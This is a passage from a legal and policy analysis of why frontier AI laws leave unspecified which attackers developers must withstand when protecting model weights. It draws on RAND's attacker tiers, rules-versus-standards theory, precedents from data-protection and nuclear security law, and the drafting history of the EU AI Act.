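# Why frontier AI laws do not say which attackers developers must withstand

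## Attacker tiers, general wording and the explanations for it

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and members of the US Congress have proposed others. The laws are partly meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some of the laws require security that is "reasonable", "appropriate" or "adequate", and others require the developer to describe its security practices. Most of the laws do not state how capable an attacker the security must stop.

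A developer under such a duty cannot tell from the text whether it must keep out a lone criminal or the intelligence service of a large state, which call for very different buildings, staff and computer networks. Lawmakers have described attackers elsewhere. A nuclear site in the United States must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", an attacker described by its numbers, weapons, skills and inside help. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a class of sophisticated attacker. An explanation must therefore cover both why most frontier AI laws specify no attacker and why the law California passed a year later left out SB 1047's wording.

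Evidence for any explanation of why these laws do not specify an attacker has to come mainly from the drafting record: the successive texts of a bill, committee analyses, hearing testimony, submitted letters, and governors' signing and veto messages.

### RAND's tiers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out a public scale of attackers. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government information security specialists and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. They focused on weights because producing them accounts for most of the cost of making a model (training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million), and a thief who has them needs little more than the model's architecture and the computing power to run it.

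The scale has five attacker tiers, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). Each tier is a defined level of skill, money and access. RAND sets the tiers by the resources behind a single operation, as follows.

| Tier | Label | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
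| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
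| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

The labels are only illustrations, and where a label and its definition differ, the definition applies. No definition names a country. The definitions also do not depend on a particular hacking technique, which may be why they have lasted. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused them unchanged for a different asset, the methods and know-how behind AI progress.

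RAND matched each attacker tier with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker, and so on up the scale, though RAND claims less for SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Each level has a list of security measures and includes those of the levels below it. RAND did not offer the levels as a compliance regime and took no position on which level a given model needs, so a legislature that adopted the scale would still have to make that choice.

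The choice of attacker tier greatly affects what a developer has to do. To meet RAND's benchmark for withstanding OC3, for example, a developer that sells access to its model over the internet would have to keep the weights in centrally managed storage and let authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. It would also need a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security, and an elite outside team to attack the system with knowledge of its design and code. These measures are demanding, but a company could see them as an extension of what good security departments already do.

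Withstanding OC5 requires eight independent layers of security. Except for production use, the weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, in rooms where everyone works under supervision and most communication hardware is disabled. Software and hardware must come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. Engineers are not allowed to plug an external device into the isolated network, even to find a critical production fault.

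The difference exists because the stronger attacker has methods that the weaker one lacks. RAND's experts scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), assuming a single operation against an ordinary technology company. They rated social engineering, which tricks employees into giving access, at 5 for both OC3 and OC5. Getting an agent hired by the target scored 1 for OC3 and 5 for OC5, and so did evading physical access controls. A developer that planned only for criminals would therefore have little reason to vet its recruits the way a spy agency does.

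In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to get there. Work on the requirements has since begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision published in 2026, uses RAND's term and calls for data-centre standards that can be updated, but its publication is no evidence that any developer meets it. The experts also disagreed more about the higher tiers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A legislator who consulted the report in 2024 would have found that developers could not yet meet a duty to withstand OC5, and that a duty to withstand OC3 would leave the models exposed to any capable state. A duty to withstand OC4 lay between the two, but would have reduced productivity by an amount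 on which the experts also disagreed.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, as with a speed limit, but a court or regulator decides after the event what a standard requires, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. "Reasonable security" is a standard, and "appropriate" and "adequate" security are also standards until somebody specifies what they require.

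Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules and standards by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, since lawmakers must gather the information and settle the content beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because each person subject to it must work out what it requires, and each adjudicator must do so again. Suppose a rule costs *R* to create and *r* each time it is applied, while a standard costs *S* to create and *s* each time. If *R* exceeds *S* and *s* exceeds *r*, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications passes (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often and in similar form, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

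This reasoning makes a reasonable case for general wording in frontier AI laws, because few companies train such models, their systems differ, and a legislature would have to gather a lot of information to write a good rule for them. But Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. For model weights, that content may well be settled only after a theft, which cannot be undone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

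Security engineers have had a similar debate. General frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved away from predefined levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepted that this works where an organisation bears most of the losses from a breach. It objected to the approach where a breach would harm the public, because organisations left to themselves can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. It also conceded that a prescriptive list may distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses.

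*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012), a later restatement, separates two easily confused questions: how detailed a legal command is, and when it receives its detail. A duty to withstand an OC3 attacker would be brief, but it would settle the aim in advance and leave the developer to choose its own locks, software and staff. Some doubt would remain, since RAND itself called it challenging and even controversial to judge whether a real system meets a given level. Still, the duty would exclude the reading that a defence against amateurs is enough. Lawmakers could have specified the attacker and still left the means flexible, and any explanation for the omission has to account for that.

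### Five explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is technology-neutral drafting, which means writing a law around its aim instead of particular techniques so that it does not go out of date. If this was the reason, sponsors and committee staff should have said that they feared obsolescence, and the rest of the statute should show the same restraint. The text should also assign someone, such as a regulator or standards body, to supply the details later. The explanation is weaker if a statute that does not specify attackers fixes other technical quantities, such as the amount of computation that brings a model under the law. Another difficulty is that attacker tiers already describe resources, not techniques. A drafter could reply that budgets also go out of date, because tools become cheaper and $10,000 buys a better attack every year. That would be a good reply, but it is evidence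 for this explanation only if someone involved in the drafting made it.

Lawmakers may instead have been reluctant to name foreign states. A statute that required defences against a particular country's intelligence service would be a diplomatic statement, and American state legislatures do not conduct foreign policy. If this was the reason, early drafts or testimony might mention countries that later versions drop, or officials might have warned of the diplomatic consequences. Yet a law can describe a state-sized attacker without naming a country, as RAND's definitions do by giving headcount and budget. Reluctance to name states would explain why a law does not mention China or Russia, but not why it does not mention an attacker with 100 people and $10 million. The explanation would be much weaker if drafters also deleted descriptions that named no country, or if the same legislature freely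 named foreign adversaries in other provisions on AI.

The third possible explanation is secrecy. Governments classify much of what they know about the most capable attackers, and lawmakers may have felt unable to specify a threat they could not see. Some evidence supports this. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and there was much more agreement about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. If secrecy was the obstacle, lawmakers with access to classified information should specify more than those without it. Congress, whose intelligence committees receive classified briefings, should therefore write more precise attacker descriptions than the California and New York legislatures. The opposite pattern would count against this explanation, as would a legislative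 record in which nobody asks for a briefing, a classified annex or an agency with clearance to fill in the details. Secrecy also cannot have prevented lawmakers from copying a tier out of a published report, although it may have made them less confident about which tier to pick.

If industry lobbying explains the general wording, the record should show a draft that specified the attacker, company objections to that wording, and a later draft that omitted it, ideally in language resembling what the companies proposed. Developers had a motive, because the higher security levels are expensive. They also knew far better than any legislature what compliance would cost, and a general standard lets them use that knowledge when they argue over what is reasonable. But motive is weak evidence, and timing alone is only slightly stronger, because many parts of a bill change at once. The companies' letters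 matter most. If they attacked liability or audits but not the attacker wording, or if the first draft contained no such wording, the explanation weakens. It would weaken further if companies had asked for greater precision. That request would be less odd than it sounds, because RAND reports that developers' voluntary safety policies often set their levels by the threat actors a model must be secure against. But companies may accept an attacker tier in a policy they can revise and still resist it in a statute.

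Thin legislative expertise is the hardest of the five explanations to test, because it mostly predicts silence, which is compatible with all the others too. If legislators and their staff did not know that security professionals grade attackers, the subject would never come up in their hearings, and their analyses would treat "security" as a single thing. Comparing bills over time would give better evidence. RAND's scale was public by mid-2024, so if ignorance was the obstacle, later bills should be more specific than earlier ones, at least where witnesses or advisers told a committee about the scale. If a committee analysis explained the tiers and the bill that followed left them out, that would all but rule out ignorance for that bill.

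More than one of these explanations can be true of the same law. A legislature that lacks expertise is easier to lobby, and a sponsor who has conceded to companies may sincerely believe that flexible wording will stay relevant longer. The explanations may also vary by place, so one that is true of the EU may not be true of Illinois.

### Two rivals

The drafting record may point to other causes, such as lawmakers copying earlier wording. "Reasonable" security is a familiar legal phrase that does not specify attackers, so a drafter who borrows it may leave them unspecified without ever deciding to. Copying should leave evidence, such as identical phrases or a sponsor's remark that the bill should match another jurisdiction's. It would not explain the omission where the source text described attackers and the copy does not, because someone must have removed the description. Even where lawmakers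 did copy, the earlier law's omission would still need explaining.

The other rival explanation is that lawmakers chose disclosure over substantive duties. A statute that requires a developer to publish its security practices, but not to reach any level of security, has no natural place for an attacker tier. The attacker wording would then have disappeared with the duty it belonged to, even if nobody objected to the wording itself. If this is right, sponsors should have described transparency as the law's purpose, and the wording and the duty should have been removed in the same revision. The explanation does not cover laws that kept a substantive duty and still specified no attacker. It is also not quite complete for disclosure laws, since a legislature can require a developer to publish which attackers its defences are built to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues framed their whole scheme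 around the question of what an organisation would need to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. A disclosure law could require developers to answer that question without prescribing which attackers they must withstand.

### What drafting records cannot show

Comparing two versions of a bill can show when a passage was deleted, to within days or weeks, but seldom who asked for the deletion. Much of the bargaining over legislation happens in meetings and phone calls that leave no public trace, and a company with good access may not need to write a letter. The public record therefore understates the role of lobbying, and that of secrecy even more, because a classified briefing that shaped a bill would be deliberately left out.

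Stated reasons also need careful reading. A sponsor who has made a concession has an incentive to call it flexibility. A veto message explains why a governor rejected a bill as a whole and may not mention a particular definition in it. Legislators can vote for the same sentence for different reasons, or with no view about it, and motives that nobody wrote down cannot be recovered from the text.

The best available evidence for why a law uses general wording is a reason that a drafter gave for that wording at the time, although the drafter may have chosen that reason because it was convenient. A pattern that fits an explanation, such as a deletion soon after an industry letter, is weaker evidence, and much weaker if a second explanation would also account for it. Silence is evidence against an explanation only if someone would have been obliged to speak had the explanation been true.

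## How earlier security laws described the attacker, 1967 to 2022

Legislators who began writing AI bills in the early 2020s could borrow from two older kinds of security law. Data protection laws required companies to keep personal information reasonably secure and left courts and regulators to decide what that meant. Nuclear regulations described the attackers that a power plant had to defeat, and exempted its owner from defending against an enemy state. But those regulations rest on a statute that is about as vague as any data protection law.

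### "Reasonable" security in California

California's *AB 1950* (2004) requires businesses that own or license personal information about Californians to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information". They must protect the information from unauthorised access, destruction, use, modification or disclosure. The law does not describe who might cause these harms, and it does not define "reasonable".

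The incident behind the bill may partly explain this. A law firm's article on Mondaq (2004), a legal commentary website, traces AB 1950 to an incident in Los Angeles in which a television production mistakenly used documents containing NBC employees' personal details as props. Nobody had attacked NBC, so the legislature may have had little reason to distinguish between levels of attacker.

In the article, the firm also explained the wording, writing that the bill's sponsor "consciously chose" an open-ended requirement that could vary with circumstances and evolve as technology improved. This is the reasoning behind technology-neutral drafting. The explanation dates from within months of the law's passage, but it is second-hand. The firm did not quote the sponsor, and its lawyers had negotiated over the bill for internet service providers. Still, the firm had no obvious motive to invent the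 explanation, since it considered the approach sensible policy but complained that companies got "almost no guidance" and that the uncertainty might help plaintiffs' lawyers.

The firm claimed credit for changes to other parts of the bill. Its lawyers had narrowed the definition of personal information and limited the duty to businesses that "own or license" data, where an earlier version covered those that "obtain" it. The second change exempted companies that only store data for others. Lobbying therefore influenced who had to comply and for which data, but the firm did not claim to have weakened the security standard, though it would have had a strong reason to tell clients if it had.

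AB 1950 was mostly neutral about technology, but it did single out encryption. Information falls outside the law if the business has encrypted or redacted both the person's name and the sensitive details attached to it. The legislature left the type and strength of encryption to each business.

Other laws of the time did mention threats. California's *Civil Code section 1798.21* (1977) tells state agencies to protect their records against "anticipated threats or hazards". In *Compliance with California Privacy Laws*, Milewski (2006) pointed to similar phrases in the federal security rules for financial institutions and health care, and advised businesses to draw on both sets of rules when working out what AB 1950 required. Milewski also warned that a business that followed both might still be liable under the California law. Such phrases require an organisation to think about attackers but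 let it decide which ones to anticipate, so a company that expects only amateurs can build defences against amateurs.

In 2015 Mike Gatto, a California assemblyman, tried to define "reasonable" security more precisely. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 83 (Gatto)* (2015), his bill would have required businesses to identify "reasonably foreseeable internal and external risks", design safeguards accordingly and reassess them regularly. Whether the security was reasonable would have depended on the type of information, the foreseeability of threats, widely accepted practice, and cost.

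The committee's staff had attackers in mind. They cited the recent theft of records on an estimated 4 to 18 million federal workers from the Office of Personnel Management, and wrote that even state-of-the-art systems needed continual reassessment when they faced persistent threats. An earlier version of the bill had judged security by the degree of "privacy risk". Gatto amended it to use the type of information instead, which the staff explained partly by saying that some data needs more protection simply because it sells for more on the underground market. That explanation roughly describes an attacker who steals for profit, but the bill did not define an attacker and left each business to decide which threats it could foresee.

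Gatto said consumers needed standards "as flexible and timely as the changing technology landscape". This is better evidence than the law firm's remark about AB 1950 because it comes from the bill's author, but it only explains why he preferred flexible standards in general. He did not say that he had considered describing attackers and rejected the idea.

Business groups opposed AB 83, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned of higher costs and more litigation. The committee reported detailed objections to the new categories of protected data, such as location information, which the Chamber called vague and overbroad. It reported no specific complaint about the foreseeability of threats. It did report that the coalition objected generally to "heightened security procedures", so the groups may have disliked the criteria too, but they mainly opposed the bill's scope.

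A later bill, Assemblyman Chad Mayes's AB 1035, would have counted a security programme as reasonable if it reasonably conformed to either of two documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. To avoid becoming outdated, the bill referred to the current version of each document, or to one that NIST had revised within the year before the breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1035 (Mayes)* (2019) nevertheless advised legislators to remove the references to both documents.

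The staff's objection was well informed. NIST leaves each organisation to adapt its main framework, and had warned that "compliance with the Framework" could mean very different things to different people. The other document dealt with protecting sensitive federal information held outside government, and the staff thought it less suitable as guidance for ordinary businesses. They concluded that writing such guidance into the law could confuse both compliance and litigation. Legislative staff had examined a technical security standard closely and still preferred the undefined word, which counts against the idea that general wording always comes from ignorance, at least for this committee. The analysis never discusses attacker tiers, so it does not show that the staff knew about them.

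California reused the 2004 wording in later legislation. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets consumers sue over certain breaches if a business has violated a security duty that uses AB 1950's phrase. The California Legislature's *Civil Code Section 1798.81.5* (2023), the current form of the AB 1950 provision, extends the duty to businesses that "maintain" data and still uses the term "reasonable security". This reuse supports the copying explanation, because a California drafter who needed a security duty for AI companies could take one from the state's own code.

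### "Appropriate" security in Europe and the FTC's cases

The European Union took a similar position in Article 32 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". Organisations must take into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article lists encryption, resilience, recovery and regular testing as measures to use where appropriate.

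This wording gives an organisation more guidance than AB 1950 does. A hospital with millions of patient records must do more than a shop with a mailing list, and the duty expands to include better defences as the state of the art advances. But risk in Article 32 mainly means the likelihood and severity of the consequences. An organisation has to consider attackers to estimate the likelihood, but the regulation does not specify which ones. In December 2022 the EU used similar language in NIS2, its directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important services. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures based on an "all-hazards approach", so the same assessment covers floods, power failures and foreign intelligence services.

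The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, developed a security standard without a general data security statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair" business practices, which the agency argued included careless data security. The obvious complaint was that companies could not tell from the word "unfair" what security they needed.

Wyndham, a hotel group, made that complaint after hackers entered its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card information of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that the company had, among other failings, stored card data in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Wyndham's complaint in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). It held that companies are entitled to fair notice of what a statute covers, but that the FTC did not have to tell Wyndham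 beforehand exactly which security practices it required. The statute weighs harm to consumers against the benefits of a practice, and a company accused of such serious failings could have foreseen that a court might rule against it.

Wyndham was an easy case for a general standard because almost any definition of reasonable security rules out guessable passwords, whoever the attacker is. The decision is much less helpful to a company that has strong defences against criminals but loses its data to a state.

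Three years later the FTC lost a case because its order was too vague. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce the order. A court may later have to punish a company for disobeying such an order, so the order has to specify what the company must do or stop doing. A court could not have judged from this one whether LabMD had obeyed.

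The two decisions are compatible because *Wyndham* concerned notice under a statute and *LabMD* concerned an order directed at one company. Under them, a legislature can write a general duty, but it is risky for an agency to repeat the same general words when it enforces that duty, so someone eventually has to supply the details. In AI laws modelled on these precedents, leaving the attacker unspecified would matter less if a regulator had the power and knowledge to specify one later.

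### The enemy state in American nuclear law

Nuclear regulators had to decide much earlier whether private companies should prepare for attack by a foreign state. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing proceedings because he feared an attack from Cuba. He argued that the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, should consider the whole period when the reactors would probably run, 1970 to 2011, not just the political situation of 1967.

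The Atomic Energy Commission refused to consider enemy attacks on reactors, and in 1967 it made this refusal a regulation. The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, does not require applicants for reactor licences to provide special protection against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Siegel challenged both the rule and the construction permits, but lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

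The Commission gave three reasons on the record, which *Siegel* recounts. First, a civilian company could not accurately predict an enemy attack or design defences against it. Second, Americans had traditionally relied on the military for such defence and shared the burden as citizens. Third, much of the relevant information was unavailable, partly because the government had classified it, and the Commission thought it undesirable to discuss the rest in public hearings.

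The last of these reasons is the secrecy explanation, stated by a regulator. It is harder to judge how much secrecy influenced the Commission, which gave two other reasons alongside it in its decision on the Turkey Point permits. When the Commission adopted the rule a few weeks later, the justification that the court quoted emphasized the military's responsibility and the impossibility of building a reactor to withstand "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons". Secrecy may have reinforced a decision that the Commission would have made anyway. The court understood the Commission to believe that a duty to withstand foreign enemies would stifle civilian nuclear power altogether.

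The rule is also relevant to the reluctance to name foreign states. Siegel had named Cuba and cited its government and its leader's instability. The Commission answered his objection with language that covers every enemy country without naming any. Since 1967, then, regulators have had a way to refer to hostile states without causing a diplomatic incident.

The enemy-state rule benefited companies because it mentions the most dangerous attacker only to relieve them of responsibility for it. An AI developer might welcome a similar clause, since it would rule out the claim that reasonable security includes stopping a foreign intelligence service. Companies therefore do not all have an interest in vague wording. A company would want the law to define the attacker if it expected the definition to exempt it from stopping states, but not if it expected to have to withstand a highly capable attacker.

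An air force can see a bombing raid and try to intercept it, but a foreign service that copies a computer file may never encounter the military. The argument that national defence is the real safeguard is therefore weaker for AI companies. The argument about practicability is stronger, because RAND judged in 2024 that protection against the most capable states was not yet achievable.

### How the design basis threat combines publication and secrecy

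Under the enemy-state rule, nuclear plants still had to prepare for other attackers. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing, began to define those attackers, called the design basis threat, in a separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.1. The version it adopted in 2007 describes them publicly but withholds the most sensitive details.

The regulation distinguishes sabotage that could release radiation from theft of material that could be used in a weapon. For sabotage, it describes a violent external assault by attackers who may come as a single group or as several groups through different entrances, and who may use stealth or deception. They are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, can arrive by land or water, and know enough about the plant to find the equipment they need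 to destroy. An insider may help them, either by passing on information or by disabling alarms and joining the attack. The regulation also includes an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

This text describes the kind of attacker a plant must defeat, but not the size of the assault force or the vehicle bomb. The NRC puts those details in guidance that it withholds from the public. It classifies some of it and protects the rest as Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified material. Plant staff who have passed the necessary checks can read the parts they need, and operators must design their defences accordingly. The NRC then tests those defences with mock attacks.

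After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat. The order, in section 651 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, listed twelve factors that the NRC had to consider, including attacks by "multiple coordinated teams of a large number of individuals", help from several employees, suicide attacks, threats from water and air, large explosives, and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant. The section also required mock attacks at least once every three years.

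Congress wrote attacker characteristics into a public statute even though the government certainly held classified information on the subject. It told the NRC, which had access to classified information, to consider a list of characteristics and left it some discretion over the outcome, so Congress did not have to choose the final numbers itself. For example, the NRC declined to make plant operators defend against a deliberate aircraft attack, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that choice in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

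This history considerably weakens the secrecy explanation. Classification can explain why a law omits the size of an attacking force or the particular tools of a foreign service, but not why it omits any description of attackers. Section 651 and the NRC's regulation show that a public text can describe attackers while a protected document supplies the details. This arrangement requires a regulator whose staff can see classified information and companies that can receive it. Congress can create or use such a regulator much more easily than a state legislature can. A state could still publish a general description, but it might reasonably doubt that it could supply the details.

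Keeping the details secret can hide industry's objections from the public, which matters for the lobbying explanation. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had revised its design basis threat. NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the nuclear industry objected to them. The GAO thought this created the appearance that the threat was based on what industry considered feasible to resist, but it did not establish that industry pressure caused the changes. The episode shows that naming the attacker in law does not end the argument over how strong the attacker should be, and may move that argument into documents that the public cannot read.

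The nuclear statute remained general throughout. When President Eisenhower recommended the legislation that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, he warned that it would be unwise "to try to anticipate by law all of the many problems" ahead. Congress gave the regulator broad responsibility, and the court in *Siegel* called the scheme "virtually unique" in the freedom it allowed. The Act requires "adequate protection" but doesn't define it, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Public Citizen*. For decades, then, the detailed description of the attacker came from the regulator rather than the statute. A frontier AI law that uses "adequate" has a respectable precedent in the Act, but the Act also gave an expert agency the power to decide what adequate protection must withstand.

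### Why congressional drafters leave statutes open

Vague wording is also common in legislation unrelated to security. The law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman investigated its causes in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). They asked 137 congressional counsel from both parties and both chambers 171 questions, on subjects ranging from the use of dictionaries and legislative history to how drafters thought courts and agencies would read their work.

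The counsel attributed ambiguity to lack of time, the complexity of the issue, and the need for votes from members who would agree on a phrase but not on anything more exact. Drafters also deliberately leave some matters for an agency to settle. Nearly all the respondents accepted that agencies should fill gaps in the details of implementation, but only a minority said the same of major policy questions.

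That last distinction is hard to apply to security law. Choosing locks and software is plainly implementation, but deciding whether a company must withstand a criminal gang or a state looks more like policy, since it determines how much the company must spend and how much risk the public must bear. The survey suggests that many congressional drafters would not intend to leave this decision to an agency if they saw it as policy, but that most would if they saw it as a technical matter. The survey does not show which view people drafting an AI bill would take.

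It also adds an explanation other than lobbying or secrecy. A coalition may agree on "reasonable" because each member expects the word to mean something different. This can happen without any company asking for it, and the members have little incentive to record the compromise, because doing so might make the agreement collapse.

Gluck and Bressman's findings about congressional staff apply only partly to the bodies that wrote most frontier AI laws. Congressional counsel work with large committee staffs and can usually delegate to a federal agency. State legislatures often have shorter sessions and fewer specialists, and an attorney general with no special expertise in AI may enforce their laws. In California, outside organisations frequently sponsor bills. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiate its text, often intending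 technical standards or later Commission acts to complete it. Shortage of time and the need for compromise probably matter in all these places, but the proportions found among congressional staff may not hold in California or the EU.

### The argument over technology neutrality

The main argument for technology-neutral drafting is that legislatures revise statutes slowly, while companies can change their systems every few months. A law that requires a particular kind of encryption may soon require something insecure. Requiring security appropriate to the risk instead allows the law to remain in force as methods change. The GDPR's preamble adds that if protection depended on the techniques an organisation uses, the organisation could evade its duties by switching to others.

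Paul Ohm, an American legal scholar, argued against this approach for police surveillance laws in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A technology-neutral law automatically covers inventions its drafters never considered, and the balance they struck between police powers and privacy may not suit those inventions. A law tied to a particular technology stops applying when the technology changes, which Ohm saw as an advantage because the legislature then has to reconsider the problem.

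His argument applies only partly to security duties, because an outdated security law may leave the public unprotected until legislators amend it, whereas an outdated surveillance law may leave the police without a power. Still, Ohm identified a real weakness of general standards. A duty of "reasonable" security that began with misplaced employee records can later cover assets that foreign intelligence services want, without any legislator having decided how it should apply to those assets.

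The NRC added land vehicle bombs to its design basis threat regulation in 1994 and cyber attacks in 2007, but both times it kept its earlier description of attackers as dedicated people with military training. This is some evidence that general attributes go out of date more slowly than lists of weapons, and a reason to doubt that fear of obsolescence alone would require a legislature to leave out the attacker. The numbers behind the description may go out of date faster, but the NRC can revise those without returning to Congress.

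## The EU AI Act settles on "adequate" protection, 2021 to 2024

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those "with systemic risk", to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It does not specify which attackers "adequate" protection must stop, and none of the main drafts of the clause described an attacker.

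### The drafts of 2021 to mid-2023

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. As Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out, this was before the public launch of the first generative AI tools, and the proposal had no specific rules for them. Its cybersecurity article covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. These had to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" and resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they worked. The article listed some techniques attackers might use, including data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make it err), but it did not describe the attackers' skills or resources.

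That choice fits poorly with technology-neutral drafting, which would have left out the techniques first. The Commission probably included the list because it was regulating products and worried about systems that malfunction when tampered with. The article did not deal with model theft, which was a different problem.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), one of several negotiating notes with that title, summarises it. The Council added an article on general-purpose AI systems but let the Commission adjust the requirements for them later through implementing acts (detailed rules the Commission adopts under a law). Those requirements included the cybersecurity article, so the governments postponed deciding how secure a general-purpose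 system should be.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed Article 28b, which placed a direct duty on developers of "foundation models", models trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *AI Act* (2023), developers would have to design these models to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, cybersecurity and other qualities throughout their lifecycle. The wording closely resembles the Commission's article on high-risk systems, which is some evidence that Parliament's drafters copied it. Both articles treated cybersecurity as a quality of the product and did not mention the buildings and computers where a developer keeps its model.

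### The closing negotiations

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted compromises for the other governments to consider.

In the Council of the EU's note of October 17, the Presidency suggested extra duties for "very capable foundation models". Outside testers would regularly look for vulnerabilities, developers would assess and reduce risks, and independent auditors would check compliance. The list did not include cybersecurity. The Presidency was sketching possible areas of agreement and had not yet drafted articles, so the omission does not show that anyone had rejected Parliament's requirement.

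The duty returned six weeks later in the Council of the EU's note of November 28, in which the Presidency proposed that developers of models with systemic risk should "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The clause now covered the machines and premises as well as the model, which made it much better suited to preventing theft. The note does not explain why "adequate" had replaced "appropriate", but the change probably matters little because neither word specifies an attacker.

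The Commission, rather than the Presidency, may have written the security clause. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that when several governments resisted the Presidency's earlier plans, the Commission offered a compromise text, which became the basis for further talks. A leaked draft of December 6, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), marks its changes against "Commission compromise proposal v2". However, neither the leaked draft nor the Council's note names the clause's author.

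Between November 28 and December 6, the negotiators changed much of the text around the security clause. They lowered the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and added duties to test models adversarially and report energy consumption. They did not change the wording of the security clause itself, and the version in the published law differs only by a hyphen.

The final trilogue began that day, and negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within its first 22 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The wording on security attracted little criticism. Hacker (2023), a law professor, called the list of duties "fairly comprehensive and good" the day after the deal. He objected that the computing threshold was too high, so the duties would cover only a few models.

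The final Act explains the security duty in its recitals, which help to interpret an EU law but do not impose duties. Under Recital 115, protection should last "along the entire model lifecycle", if appropriate, and developers should consider dangers including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft. The recital suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. The Commission had already used this test in its 2021 article on high-risk systems.

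The recital clearly addresses the theft of model weights. It specifies what a developer should protect and what might go wrong, but not which attackers might be responsible.

The December 6 draft contains proposed recitals on systemic risk, copyright and other matters, but none on protecting models from theft, so the drafters probably added this part of the recital during the technical work that followed the political agreement. The Council's notes predate that work and do not show who asked for the addition.

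### How the Act leaves detail to codes and standards

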